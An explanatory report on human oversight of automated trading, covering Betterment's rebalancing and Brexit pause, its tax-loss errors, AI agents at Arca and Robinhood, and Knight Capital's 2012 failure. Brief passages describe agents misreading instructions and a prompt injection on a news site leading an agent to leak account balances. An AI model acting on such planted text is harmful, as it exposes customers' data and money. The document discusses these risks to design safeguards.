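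Traders can also question the order itself. The TRADE (2026) described Quoniam Asset Management's Frankfurt desk as combining quantitative discipline with hands-on execution, with traders who act as sparring partners to portfolio managers. A trader who expects trading costs of almost 1% on a purchase can ask whether the investment is still worthwhile, whereas an execution algorithm normally carries out the order without that check.

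The risk of rogue orders is a weaker reason to send only large orders to a trader. A trader may notice an order with an extra zero, but can also dismiss a warning about it, as a Citigroup trader did in 2022. If a faulty system keeps repeating a small order, each one is too small to go to a trader, and only a limit on the running total would stop them.

A trader at one firm also cannot see whether other firms' systems are about to sell the same shares. The Bank of England warned in November 2026 that increasingly autonomous AI could amplify volatility and pressure on liquidity (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). Its Financial Policy Committee considered what might happen if many agents responded to similar information. A trader who slows a sale in a falling market could reduce the damage, but the client might lose more if the price keeps falling.

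Brokers' attitudes could hold back automation too. Euromoney's *Trading desks experiment with the power of AI for alpha generation* quotes Medan Gabbay of Quod Financial, which sells trading software, on using AI to invest: "your brokers won't accept it". He had had the most success using AI for automated testing. Brokers have accepted orders from ordinary execution software for decades, so his objection is probably about AI that makes investment decisions.

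### How much autonomy firms allow

The Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) asked about AI agents in a survey published in October 2026 as the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 80% of the 105 firms that answered the detailed questions had deployed agents.

The survey's categories of autonomy overlap. Of the firms, 80% used agents to support decisions, 46% had agents that could carry out actions within predefined rules, and 22% had agents that needed human approval for certain actions. Only 2%, or about two firms, had agents that could start and carry out actions with limited human involvement at the time. At most 9% expected to have agents carrying out trades, or doing similarly sensitive work, within the next year.

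A desk could send nearly all its orders automatically and still report that no AI agent executes its trades, because an ordinary execution algorithm need not count as one. The other 91% therefore do not necessarily place their orders by hand. The respondents also included banks and insurers, so the results for asset managers alone may differ.

The Financial Times reported in November that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater were among the firms that do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to a summary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). Bridgewater's inclusion is hard to reconcile with its machine-learning fund, unless the claim covers only AI agents or people check the fund's decisions before it trades.

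Surveys closer to the trading desk are older. *Great expectations for AI in equity trading* (Crisil Coalition Greenwich, 2025), which uses data from 2024, reports that 15% of buy-side share traders said they already used internal AI technology in execution, and another 24% planned to within a year. These figures understate how much of the work was automatic because they exclude tools from brokers and software companies, such as algo wheels, which distribute orders among brokers' algorithms according to preset rules. Nearly 80% of the traders expected AI to have a significant effect on optimising algorithms.

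More recent surveys show that firms use AI widely but are less enthusiastic about letting it act independently. Lyudvig (2026) reported in *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* that nearly half the firms in a capital markets survey had generative AI in production. Randall (2026) reported in *AI spending in asset management tops $100m as agent adoption stalls* that asset managers and private equity firms planned to spend an average of $103 million each on AI over the next 12 months, even as their adoption of agents slowed.

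Survey answers depend heavily on what "autonomy" means. A loosely worded survey could count both an agent that files documents without asking and one that buys shares without asking as autonomous. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, found in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy, CIO Dive reported. That is about 58% of all the firms, compared with 2% in the UK survey's top category. Yet Microsoft's *How Frontier Firms use agentic AI to gain an edge* cites research by the market research firm IDC in which only about 4% of financial institutions thought agents should have full autonomy.

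A more informative measure for a trading desk would be the share of orders that reach the market without a trader seeing them, by value as well as by number. If software sends 900 orders of $100,000 each and traders handle 100 orders of $5 million each, the desk has automated 90% of its orders but only about 15% of their total value.

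## Betterment: automatic rebalancing and the 2016 trading pause

Automated advisers, or robo-advisers, manage too many small portfolios for people to follow each one. Betterment, a New York firm, managed about $65 billion this way in November 2025. Betterment (2026) tells clients in its brochure that its investment staff generally do not monitor individual accounts directly. They develop and oversee the algorithms, and an investment committee is responsible for the strategies.

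These algorithms follow fixed rules and mostly predate today's AI models, but EU guidance from 2026 includes rebalancing in its definition of algorithmic trading. A later section covers this guidance.

### From a target to an order

A client tells Betterment what the money is for and when they will need it. The software recommends a split between shares and bonds, and the client accepts it or chooses another. Betterment then invests mainly in exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold many shares or bonds and trade on an exchange like a single share.

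As prices change, the portfolio drifts from its target weights. According to Betterment's *How and when will my portfolio be rebalanced?*, the firm measures drift by adding up how far each asset class is from its target and dividing by two. It halves the total because each extra percentage point in one class means one less in another.

Some investors rebalance on fixed dates. Rebalancing more often keeps a portfolio closer to its targets but raises trading costs, according to Vanguard's paper *Rational rebalancing*. Betterment instead sets a limit on drift, generally three percentage points, and its software rebalances a portfolio that exceeds it.

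For example, a $1 million portfolio might have a target of 60% shares and 40% bonds, with a five-point limit on drift from that target. Shares then fall 20% while bonds hold their value.

| | Shares | Bonds | Total | Share weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $600,000 | $400,000 | $1,000,000 | 60% |
| After the fall | $480,000 | $400,000 | $880,000 | 54.5% |
| After rebalancing | $528,000 | $352,000 | $880,000 | 60% |

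Drift is now almost 5.5 points, so the software has to buy $48,000 of shares. Betterment's usual three-point limit would have triggered a purchase after a fall of about 12%.

The software uses new money before it sells anything. If the client deposited $9,000 that day, putting it all into shares would lift their weight just above 55%, and the software would not need to sell any bonds. A deposit of $120,000 would be needed to return shares to 60% without a sale.

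Without a deposit, the software sells $48,000 of bonds. In a taxable account, it also has to choose which ones. Suppose the client would make a taxable gain of $8,000 by selling the part of the bond fund bought years ago, but a loss of $1,000 by selling the rest, which was bought recently. The software would normally sell the recent purchase.

The software also has to check what it buys, because US tax rules disallow a loss if the investor buys a substantially identical investment within 30 days of the sale. If it sold the client's usual share fund at a loss last week, buying that fund back now would lose the tax benefit. Betterment's *Rebalancing and Auto-Adjust Disclosure* (2026) describes alternative funds that help avoid this problem.

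Finally, the software combines the client's orders with those of other accounts trading the same funds, and everyone in the combined order gets the same average price. Betterment generally avoids trading in the first half hour after the market opens, when prices are often unstable.

### Where a person can intervene

The most powerful control is the target, which the client sets. If the client lowers it to 50% after the fall, the software will sell $40,000 of shares instead of buying $48,000. If the drift limit were raised to six points, the software would not trade at all. Outside financial advisers who use Betterment's platform can set this limit for their clients. Betterment sets it for everyone else and may change it without notice, though a client can ask for the account to be rebalanced only when money enters or leaves it.

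A person can also restrict a security, for example when a client's employer forbids them to own a certain fund. Someone has to decide in advance whether the software should buy a substitute or leave the portfolio off target. Advisers can also cap a client's taxable gains for the year, and the software checks every automated rebalance against the cap. Betterment has told advisers that they will soon be able to see proposed trades before the software carries them out.

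Such a preview could help an adviser with 50 clients, but Betterment could not use one to approve every client's trades. It had more than 160,000 clients in 2016, according to *Investors Can Do Better Than Betterment* (2016), and a sharp fall can push many portfolios past their limits on the same day. At one minute per client, checking them all would take about 2,700 hours, or about 440 reviewers working a full six-hour trading day.

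The reviewers would also learn little from any one trade. A $48,000 purchase looks normal whether or not the rule behind it is right, and the reviewer wouldn't know if the client had lost their job last week. Staff would do better to test the rule on unusual cases and have the software hold back exceptionally large trades. Betterment's staff can also pause trading for all clients at once, as they did in June 2016.

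### The morning after the Brexit vote

Britain voted to leave the European Union on 23 June 2016. Betterment's staff watched share prices fall overnight in Europe and in the US futures market, spokesman Joe Ziemer said in American Banker's *Robo advisers Brexit trading freeze backfires*. Betterment usually waited half an hour after the New York opening before trading, but staff extended the delay until about 11:45. Reuters' *Robo adviser Betterment suspended trading during Brexit upheaval* puts the end of the pause at noon. In either case, clients waited more than two hours after the opening.

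Ziemer said "our team" did the monitoring. The technology broadcast FPPad listed a CNBC interview with Jon Stein, then the chief executive, under a headline about why he "told clients they couldn't trade". Neither account makes clear whether Stein gave the order himself or others had to agree.

Financial advisers who used Betterment's platform received a short email that morning. A network of advisers asked when the pause would end, and the head of the platform then sent a longer explanation. Betterment did not notify its retail clients, whom Ziemer described as relying on the firm for everyday investment decisions. The same day, ThinkAdvisor's *Why Betterment Delayed Trading After Brexit Vote* (2016) reported that the firm had emailed "clients", but later reports agree that only advisers got the message.

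Betterment had the right to pause trading under its client agreement, which allowed it to suspend access without notice because of market volatility, according to InvestmentNews' *Betterment's move to halt trading following Brexit vote sparks controversy* (2016). Stein defended the decision. He told CNBC that the only thing he would change was to put a notification in the app, according to Shidler's *Betterment explains why its Brexit-sparked trading halt on Friday wasn't 'suspended' trading* (2016).

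Betterment paused mainly because of the cost of trading in an unstable market. When prices move quickly, spreads can widen, and an ETF's price can diverge from the value of the shares it holds. Both had happened in August 2015, when Betterment's half-hour delay spared its clients the worst of a brief crash. In 2016 its staff waited for spreads to narrow and for market makers, the firms that continually offer to buy and sell, to return in normal numbers.

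Among Betterment's competitors, Wealthfront said that trading was orderly that morning. SigFig's chief executive, Mike Sha, argued that a firm should halt only when trades are not executing properly, not just because prices are falling. A third, FutureAdvisor, kept trading while its human traders watched the algorithm's recommendations. The adviser Michael Kitces, who had spoken to dozens of upset colleagues, said that most of the fall came in the first half hour and that the market was flat afterwards. If so, the usual delay would have covered most of the fall, and Betterment had much less reason to wait until nearly noon.

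Aaron Klein, who ran a risk analysis firm, thought the pause was defensible for retail clients but not for advisers, who had hired Betterment to carry out their decisions. "You denied me the ability to make a judgment call," he said. Pamela Horack, an adviser, supported the pause and said it had not affected her clients, who were investing for the long term.

CFA Institute's *Controlling Trading Behavior Is a Slippery Slope for Advisers* (2016) polled readers of its newsletter for investment professionals on whether firms should limit clients' trading without explicit authorisation. Of the 644 who answered, 66% said firms should never do so. This result applies only partly to Betterment, because its clients had already agreed to let the firm choose when to trade.

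### A pause is an investment decision

During the pause, the client in the example, who had chosen 60% shares, would have stayed at 54.5%. A client who wanted to sell would have remained invested, and a client's new deposit would have stayed in cash.

Suppose the spread on the share fund had widened from 0.02% to 0.5%. A buyer typically pays about half the spread above the middle price, so buying $48,000 of shares at once would have cost about $120 instead of $5, and waiting would have saved $115. But if the price moved by 1% before trading resumed, the client would have gained or lost $480 by waiting. A client who wanted to sell all $480,000 of their shares would have lost $4,800 if the price fell another 1% in that time.

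Betterment now tells clients that it does not base trading delays on any view of whether markets will rise or fall. A pause still has these effects, whatever the firm expects. For someone investing for 20 years, the effects of a two-hour pause are usually small. They could be serious if the pause lasted several days, or if the client needed to sell that morning.

Nobody outside the firm could tell how long the pause might last. One expert asked in *What Betterment's Trading Halt After Brexit Teaches About Robo Advisors* (Hatzakis, 2016) when Betterment would have resumed trading if prices had kept falling. The firm did not tell American Banker how much volatility would trigger a pause.

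Its 2026 brochure is more specific, listing possible triggers such as sudden jumps in volatility, rapidly widening spreads, partly filled orders and securities that an exchange has halted. If a delay lasts more than 60 consecutive minutes between 10:00 and 16:00, Betterment promises to post a message for clients and email advisers. Under this rule, clients in 2016 would have been told of the delay at about 11:00, some 45 minutes before trading began. But the brochure sets no numerical threshold for starting or ending a pause and does not identify who decides. Betterment also warns clients that they may not be able to speak to a person during market turmoil.

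### Three years of missed tax losses

The pause made the news within days. Betterment's software had already begun to fail some clients by the morning of the pause, but those failures took years to come to light. They involved tax-loss harvesting, an optional service that sells an ETF that has lost value and buys a similar one. For example, if a client bought a fund for $60,000 and it is now worth $48,000, selling it produces a $12,000 loss. If the client has $12,000 of gains elsewhere, taxed at 15%, the loss saves them $1,800 in tax this year, although they may pay more when they eventually sell the replacement.

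The software originally scanned each account for such losses every trading day. In January 2016, because of constraints on trading volume, Betterment split its clients into two groups and scanned them on alternate days. Nobody analysed how this might affect clients, and Betterment did not tell them about the change, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Betterment LLC* (2023). Until 2019, Betterment still promised daily scans in some of its marketing.

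The SEC also found an undisclosed constraint and two coding errors. The constraint reduced tax-loss harvesting for clients who combined Betterment's own portfolio with one from another manager. It had a sensible purpose, to stop one portfolio from buying a fund that the other had just sold at a loss. The coding errors turned harvesting off for some clients who had turned it on. The averages below are calculated from the SEC's totals.

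| Problem | Period | Clients or accounts that lost out | Lost potential tax benefits | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scans on alternate days | January 2016 to April 2019 | About 25,000 clients | $1.9 million | $76 |
| Undisclosed constraint | September 2017 to January 2019 | At least 3,200 accounts | $1 million | About $310 |
| Two coding errors | November 2015 to January 2019 | At least 700 accounts | $1.1 million | About $1,570 |

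Betterment paid a $9 million penalty, which went into a fund for affected clients, and neither admitted nor denied the findings. Betterment (2023) said the problems involved less than 1% of all the losses it had harvested. ThinkAdvisor's *Betterment to Pay $9M SEC Fine for Tax Loss Harvesting Misstatements* (2023) quotes Betterment as expecting the median payout to clients who may have missed out to be under $100. The harm to most clients was therefore small, which made it hard to notice.

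It was also hard to notice because an account that the software wrongly skips shows no trade, just as it would if there were no losses to harvest. A person watching for strange trades would see nothing wrong. Betterment learned of one coding error from a client's question in June 2018 and of the other from an outside adviser's question in January 2019.

Betterment could have caught both errors with a simple daily check that compared the list of clients who had chosen the service with the list of accounts the software had scanned. For part of the period, though, the check would have been unreliable because Betterment had not kept accurate records of who had chosen the service.

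Betterment also failed to fully remedy two errors after discovering them. It knew that one had lasted almost three years, but it told clients only about possible missed opportunities in 2018 and compensated only some clients. It wrongly concluded that the other error had harmed nobody.

In July 2017 Betterment adopted a policy requiring compliance staff to consider whether software changes made its disclosures inaccurate. But until April 2021 it lacked adequate procedures to make sure that those staff, who reviewed the disclosures, talked to the engineers, who knew how often the software scanned accounts. Betterment now warns clients that it may not evaluate every account for tax losses or rebalancing on a given day.

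### Agents that follow written instructions

Betterment's rebalancing still follows a fixed order of priorities, according to its September 2026 disclosure. The generative AI described in its February brochure only summarises recommendations about which type of account to open. But the firm is expanding the use of AI in advisory firms' operations, according to *AI-powered tools reshape wealth management tech stack for advisors* (Randall, 2026).

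Public, a US investing platform, has gone further. In AI News' *Public.com Launches AI Investing Agents*, which covers a launch video of 31 March 2026, users describe their conditions, triggers and strategies, and AI agents carry them out continuously, including placing the trades. (The next section covers agents that customers connect to their own brokerage accounts.)

An agent of this kind could follow instructions that can't be written as a drift limit. A client might write, "Keep me at 60% shares, but don't buy in a panic." After the 20% fall, the fixed rule buys $48,000 of shares, and a reviewer can check that amount with simple arithmetic. An agent might buy the same amount, buy half or wait. Each choice could be a reasonable reading of "panic", so a reviewer would need to know what the client meant before calling any of them a mistake.

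A product could reduce this problem by turning the sentence into a fixed rule that the client approves, such as no purchases on days when the market has fallen more than 5%. The client could then test the rule on past markets. If the model instead interprets the same sentence again each day, its answer may change when the provider updates the model.

Missed trades would also become harder to find. A daily comparison could have exposed Betterment's coding errors because the firm can determine which accounts the software should have scanned. An agent that makes no trades for a month may have correctly identified a market panic and held off, or it may have stopped working. To tell which, someone would need a record of each time it evaluated a trade and why it didn't make one.

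Some clients will have no human adviser to help them check. *M1 Advisor bets AI can serve clients wealth managers turn away* (Cohen, 2026) describes an AI adviser, launched in October, that covers more than $1 billion of client assets and uses no human financial advisers. *Agentic AI tests client trust for RIAs as Schwab urges guardrails* (Burton, 2026) reports that Lisa Salvi of the broker Schwab recommends that advisory firms adopting agents set permissions and human review before an agent accesses client data. Permissions can also restrict trades. A hard limit of $50,000 a day would allow the $48,000 purchase in the example and block a mistaken order for $480,000, however the agent had interpreted its instructions.

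## Arca and Robinhood: AI agents that prepare trades and agents that place them

A firm can limit what an AI agent may do or how much money it may use. At Arca, a US wealth manager, agents prepare trades for clients but cannot place them. Robinhood, a US broker used mainly by individual investors, lets a customer's agent place trades by itself, but only in a separate account that the customer has funded.

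### A tax bill at Arca

Arca pairs engineers in New York with a team of human advisers in New Hampshire, according to General Catalyst's *Our Investment in Arca* (2026), written by one of its investors. In Latent Space's *Agents Prompt People*, an interview from October 2026, lead AI engineer Aman Singh said that an agent's task can take up to ten days. The work stops and starts as it passes between people, and the agents keep track of it.

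At a conference that month, Singh followed one client's tax payment through analysis, approval, trading and settlement, according to a summary by the organiser, AI Engineer. In the example, the client owes $100,000 in ten days and has $20,000 in cash, so the agent checks where the rest of the client's money is to find the other $80,000. Selling shares bought long ago would produce a taxable gain of $50,000 and add $7,500 in tax at a 15% rate. Selling part of a bond fund would produce a gain of $4,000 and add $600.

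The agent recommends selling the bonds and calls in an adviser, who reviews the plan, adjusts it if necessary and places the orders. The adviser might sell some of each holding instead because the client wants to keep more in bonds. The cash arrives one business day after the sale, and the payment may take another day, so an adviser who first sees the plan on day nine has little chance to ask for a better plan.

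For each client, Arca's memory system records what has happened, what comes next and who is responsible for it. An agent can therefore resume on day six a task it began on day two. But the client may have spent some of the $20,000 by then, so someone has to check the balances again before selling.

### Limits in code

If a firm instructs an agent never to sell anything without asking, the agent will usually comply, but a language model can misread an instruction or lose track of it during a long task. The agent may also encounter a prompt injection, which is text planted in an email or web page to make an agent follow an attacker's instructions.

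Singh said that Arca's safety restrictions are "fully deterministic", meaning that fixed rules in code enforce them whatever the model decides. The agents can use some tools by themselves, but none that put the client at risk. They cannot move money, sell assets or write to the client, according to *The agent can prepare the decision without owning it (Arca)* (Neely, 2026). An agent that could write to clients could give them advice that no adviser had checked, or persuade them to request a sale.

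An agent that writes its own code needs a further restriction, because the code might reach data that the agent's ordinary tools do not. Latent Space reported that when an Arca agent writes code to use client data, a separate system translates the code into a fixed format, discards the original and runs its checks on the translated version.

Neely, who advises companies on AI governance, points out that a boundary in code keeps working when the adviser is tired. He also cautions that the description comes from Arca and that nobody has verified how well the system performs.

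### Choosing among the agent's options

Neely mainly objects that an adviser who receives a finished plan decides "inside a frame the agent built". In the example, the client might also have an $80,000 deposit at another bank that matures in four days. If the agent does not know about it, the adviser compares a tax cost of $7,500 with one of $600 and correctly chooses the lower one, but the client pays $600 unnecessarily.

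An agent can also fail to raise a matter, which leaves the adviser with nothing to review. Similarly, Betterment's clients saw no trade when the software wrongly skipped their accounts.

Commercial pressure could make this worse. Kitces and Henry-Moreland (2026), in *Arca emerges from 'stealth mode' with $48 million capital raise*, wrote that Arca and a rival, Farther, hope to use their own software to become more productive and profitable than traditional advisory firms. An adviser who serves 300 clients instead of 100 has a third of the time for each, and more reason to accept a plan as written.

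Arca could reply that advisers relied on options prepared by other people long before AI. A senior adviser often cannot tell what a junior analyst has left out. A firm can check an agent more systematically. Ordinary software, rather than the agent, can list all the client's known accounts beside the plan, and the firm can require the agent to record which options it rejected and why. Advisers can also prepare some plans from scratch before they see the agent's version.

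Suppose a firm does this for 20 plans a month, and the agent misses a better option in one plan out of ten. If the advisers catch every miss, the chance that they find none is about 12% after one month and 1.5% after two. The exercise would also address another of Neely's worries, that junior advisers who only review finished plans will never learn to recognise a bad one.

People can also shape the options beforehand. At Range, another firm that presented at the conference, financial planners write and maintain the instructions that agents follow when drafting their work, according to AI Engineer.

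These measures address much of the objection, but only if the firm uses them. They would also miss the deposit if it wasn't recorded in the software and the adviser didn't know about it, so the adviser still needs to ask the client.

### Robinhood's separate account

Robinhood (2026) launched Agentic Trading on 27 May 2026. Customers connect an outside agent, such as Claude or ChatGPT, through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI agents to other software. In September, Robinhood announced agents that customers can set up inside its own app.

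By then, about 200,000 customers had opened agentic accounts and traded more than $1.6 billion, according to the comparison site Finder. That is about $8,000 of trading per account, but the average deposit may be smaller, because an agent that buys and sells the same $1,000 of shares four times also produces $8,000 of trading. The Information reported that some customers use the accounts to compare an agent's results with their own or to set agents against each other, so not all of this trading replaces decisions that people would have made themselves.

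An outside agent can place trades only in the agentic account, but according to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, it can see the account numbers, holdings, balances and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts. This access can help the agent avoid buying more technology shares for a customer who already owns a lot of them. But a customer who wants to risk $5,000 may have to reveal how they have invested another $400,000.

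Some US banks are restricting agents' access to customer accounts over concerns about unauthorised transactions, security and liability, according to International Business Times UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* (2026).

### Previews and approvals

Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists separate tools for simulating an order, placing it and cancelling it. The simulation gives warnings before a trade, but the guide does not require agents to run it first. At first, agents could only buy shares and sell those they had bought, but Robinhood has since added options and crypto.

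At launch, Robinhood promised that agents would preview orders "when appropriate", but did not define the phrase. Robinhood also launched a credit card for agents the same day, with firmer controls. InvestmentNews' *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading* reported that customers could choose to approve every card purchase, but mentioned only previews for trades.

Robinhood added trade approvals later. They are on by default for the in-app agents, so a customer reviews each trade before the agent places it. Finder reported that Robinhood was still introducing approvals for outside agents and that not all customers had access.

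A customer without access can tell an outside agent to ask before every trade, but if the agent fails to follow that instruction, the order goes through. An approval step in Robinhood's own systems would hold the order even if the agent didn't ask.

Customers can also switch approvals off, and those with an active strategy have a reason to. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, which governed employees' tests of the in-app agent before its release, allowed automated tasks to run as often as every minute. A task running that often could generate 390 approval requests in a normal trading day.

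### Notifications and the activity log

Without approvals, the customer is on the loop. Robinhood sends a push notification for every trade, and the app shows a live record of the agent's activity with its profits and losses. Both help a customer notice a problem, but the notification arrives only after the agent has made the trade.

An agent that spends $100 a minute would use up a $5,000 account in 50 minutes, so a customer who first checked their notifications after an hour-long meeting would find 50 of them and no cash left. Robinhood also plans a feature called Agent Loops, which will let agents research and trade continuously or on a schedule.

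Robinhood's launch statement says that if a trade looks wrong, its support staff can compare what the customer asked for with what the agent did. The statement does not explain how staff would see a conversation in another company's app, so customers who use an outside agent should keep their own copy of the instructions.

### What happens after a customer disconnects an agent

Customers can disconnect an agent with one tap, which Robinhood describes as a way to pause trading. Robinhood does not explain in its launch statement, overview or trading guide what happens to orders the agent has already placed.

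The employee agreement is clearer. Under its terms, disabling the in-app agent stops new instructions but does not "cancel, reverse, or unwind" any order that Robinhood has received. The terms may differ for customers and for outside agents, but it would be unwise to assume that disconnecting an agent cancels its orders.

Suppose an agent has placed an order to buy 100 shares if the price falls from $50 to $45. The customer disconnects the agent at 11:00, and the price reaches $45 at 14:00. If the order is still open, the customer owns $4,500 of shares they thought they had avoided buying.

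The safest sequence is to disconnect the agent, cancel its open orders in the app, and then decide what to do with the holdings. If the customer cancels the orders first, the agent may place them again. The agent may also have been waiting to sell the holdings at a certain price, so after disconnecting it, the customer has to watch the price or place a sell order.

Robinhood warns customers that AI-driven strategies may be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time". The disconnect button may work instantly, but the customer first has to realise that something is wrong, and by then the agent may have made dozens of trades.

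### What a funded account caps

An agent that buys shares only with cash already in the account can lose no more than the money in it, even if nobody is watching, because a share price cannot fall below zero. This limit does not cover everything that can go wrong, as the following examples for a $5,000 account show.

| What happens | Cost to the customer | Does the $5,000 cap the cost? |
|---|---|---|
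| The agent buys $5,000 of shares with cash, and they become worthless | $5,000 | Yes |
| The agent sells and replaces all its shares every trading day, at a cost of 0.1% each time | About $1,100 in a year, even if prices don't change | Yes, but the cap does nothing to slow the loss |
| The agent borrows another $5,000, buys $10,000 of shares, and they fall 60% overnight | $6,000 | No |
| The customer sells a share elsewhere at a $2,000 loss, and the agent buys the same number back a week later | A $300 tax saving, at a rate of 15%, which the customer has to wait for | No |
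| Someone obtains the data that the agent has read | Depends on how they use it | No |

The third example requires a margin account, which lets the customer borrow from the broker. The employee agreement allowed for such accounts and warned that losses could exceed the initial investment. A customer can keep a firm cap on losses by choosing a cash account and not adding money after losses. Four top-ups of $5,000 would raise a $5,000 limit to $25,000.

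In the tax example, the agent causes a cost outside its own account because the US rule on buying back an investment within 30 days covers all of a person's accounts. The agent could have seen the earlier sale in the order history, but Robinhood does not promise in its guides that the agent would check.

Customers' data are harder to protect than their money, because data sent to an outside AI provider leave Robinhood's security environment and fall under the provider's terms. In the employee tests of the in-app agent, Robinhood's contract prohibited Anthropic, the model provider, from training models on the data. Customers who bring their own agent have to check what their provider's terms allow.

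A prompt injection on a financial news site might make an agent reveal account balances to an attacker, who could then pose convincingly as Robinhood's support staff. Disconnecting the agent stops it from reading more data but does not retrieve what it has already passed on.

### Who is responsible for a bad trade

A broker carries out its customers' decisions. Robinhood tells customers who use an agent that all investment decisions are theirs and that they assume all risk for the agent's trades. Robinhood does not supervise or audit the outside agents. A US broker still has duties, such as seeking good terms for its customers' orders, and further duties when it recommends an investment.

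US law requires asset managers and advisory firms to act with care and in their clients' interests when they give advice or make investment decisions for them. If an Arca adviser follows a careless plan, the firm cannot excuse itself by arguing that the client should have monitored the agent. Robinhood has a separate subsidiary, registered as an investment adviser, that manages portfolios for customers. A customer could therefore have one Robinhood account where the company is responsible for the investment decisions and another where the customer is responsible for an agent's decisions.

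The in-app agents make this division less clear because Robinhood supplies the tools and interface as well as the account. The employee agreement stated that the agent was not an investment adviser and that its output was not a recommendation, but a regulator or court could still look at what the agent does. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) considers the legal position especially difficult when a firm also creates the pathway through which software places orders. PaymentsJournal's *Robinhood Lets AI Agents Buy Stocks for Users* also raised the question of fiduciary responsibility, the duty to put a client's interests first. Members of Congress have asked the SEC how it oversees such trading.

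Robinhood can also earn more when agents trade more often, whether or not customers make money. It charges no commission on shares, but trading firms and exchanges pay it for sending them customers' orders, The Information reported. Approvals tend to slow trading, but Robinhood turned them on by default for its own agents, so there is no sign that its financial interest determined that choice.

### When many agents sell together

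A funded account limits what a customer's own agent can lose, but other people's agents can still affect the rest of the customer's portfolio. In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) simulated a market in which AI agents use a handful of models to manage money for millions of clients. The market's worst losses were 1.47 to 1.90 times as large as they were with robo-advisers that trade periodically.

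These larger losses came from automatic rules that cut risk at the same time, for example by selling after prices had fallen by a certain amount. The agents' reliance on the same few models did not cause the losses, and spreading clients among more AI providers made no difference. Varying the rules' settings, spreading out the trades and limiting the agents' share of trading together reduced the extreme selling by 63%.

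In a replay of the 2020 crash, agents that held 10% of the market deepened the fall by about 8.6 percentage points. Robinhood's agentic accounts hold far less than that, since 10% of the US share market would be worth trillions of dollars. But in such a crash, the extra fall would cost a customer with $5,000 in an agentic account and $400,000 in an index fund about $34,000 on the fund, even if their own agent made no trades.

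## Knight Capital: 45 minutes without a working shutdown

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, its software sent millions of unwanted orders to the stock market over about 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million and had to give most of the company to the investors who rescued it.

Knight's staff could see that something was wrong long before they knew what it was. People overseeing AI may face the same problem, although Knight was a broker rather than an asset manager and its software contained no AI model. The fullest account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

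### How a missed update revived old code

Knight sent many of its orders through a router called SMARS, which split each parent order into child orders for the exchanges. On 1 August, the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) was launching a programme to attract individual investors with better prices. Knight wrote new code for SMARS so that its customers could take part.

Each order could carry a flag, a yes-or-no setting that determined which code handled it. For the new programme, Knight reused a flag that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers. It intended to replace that code with the new code, so that "yes" would now mean the new programme.

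Power Peg also no longer stopped when an order was complete. It had originally used a running count of the shares traded for each parent order to determine when to stop. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg. Without the count, an order for 500 shares would produce child orders indefinitely.

Knight began installing the new code on 27 July 2012, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. On seven servers, "yes" now started the new programme, but on the eighth it still started Power Peg.

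### From the first email to the last order

The SEC gives few exact times for events after the market opened, but newspaper reports fill some of the gaps. *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No 'Off' Switch* (Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, 2012) compares the volume of trading on the NYSE with its average over the previous seven days. Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012) quotes a Wall Street Journal report on the exchange's calls to Knight.

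| Time | In the market | What Knight's staff could see |
|---|---|---|
| 8:01 to 9:30 | Trading before the official opening | 97 automatic emails about an error |
| 9:30 | The market opens and the unwanted orders begin | Large positions building up in one account |
| 9:31 to 9:33 | Volume rises from 12% to 116% above average | The same account, on a screen without alerts |
| About 9:35 | Dozens of share prices are swinging | A phone call from the exchange |
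| 9:58 | Volume peaks at about six times the average | Positions of unknown origin, still growing |
| 10:15 | Volume is close to average again | Billions of dollars of unwanted positions |

The emails named SMARS and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Anyone who did read one might have been reassured, because Knight had stopped using Power Peg nine years earlier.

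After the market opened, Power Peg handled only 212 customer orders. SMARS turned them into millions of child orders, which resulted in more than 4 million trades, or roughly 19,000 per customer order.

Senior staff noticed at the opening that positions were accumulating in the "33 Account", which held trades that Knight's systems could not match to the unfilled part of a customer's order. The account also held positions from other sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

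Knight's main risk screen, PMON, showed positions only after trades were executed. It did not display the limits, so the person watching had to know them. When trading was heavy, the screen ran late and became inaccurate.

The 33 Account had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and sold short (sold without owning) about $3.15 billion in 74 others. At the average pace, its positions would have passed $2 million in less than a second, too fast for anyone watching a screen to react, though an automatic limit could have.

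Staff could in principle have disconnected SMARS from the market, but had no procedure for deciding when to. The technology team instead looked for the fault while the system kept trading. According to Bloomberg News' *Knight Trading Loss Linked to Dormant Software*, they searched eight sets of software before they found it.

It is not entirely clear who ended the trading. The SEC refers to when Knight "stopped sending the orders", while the Journal's wording suggests that the exchange decided to shut Knight off after several calls.

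### Why removing the new code made things worse

During the search, staff uninstalled the new code from the seven servers that had it. Those servers had been handling the orders correctly, and removing the code brought Power Peg back on all of them.

Staff had restored the old software, but orders kept arriving with the flag set to "yes" under its new meaning. Every one of these orders now triggered Power Peg, up from about one in eight before the change if Knight's systems had spread them evenly.

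The engineer John Allspaw wrote in Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013) that it was unsurprising for a team to return to the last version known to work. He also cautioned against treating the SEC's order as an explanation of the accident. The SEC compared Knight's conduct with the rules and did not investigate why the technician was confident that all eight servers had the new code, or why staff later suspected that code.

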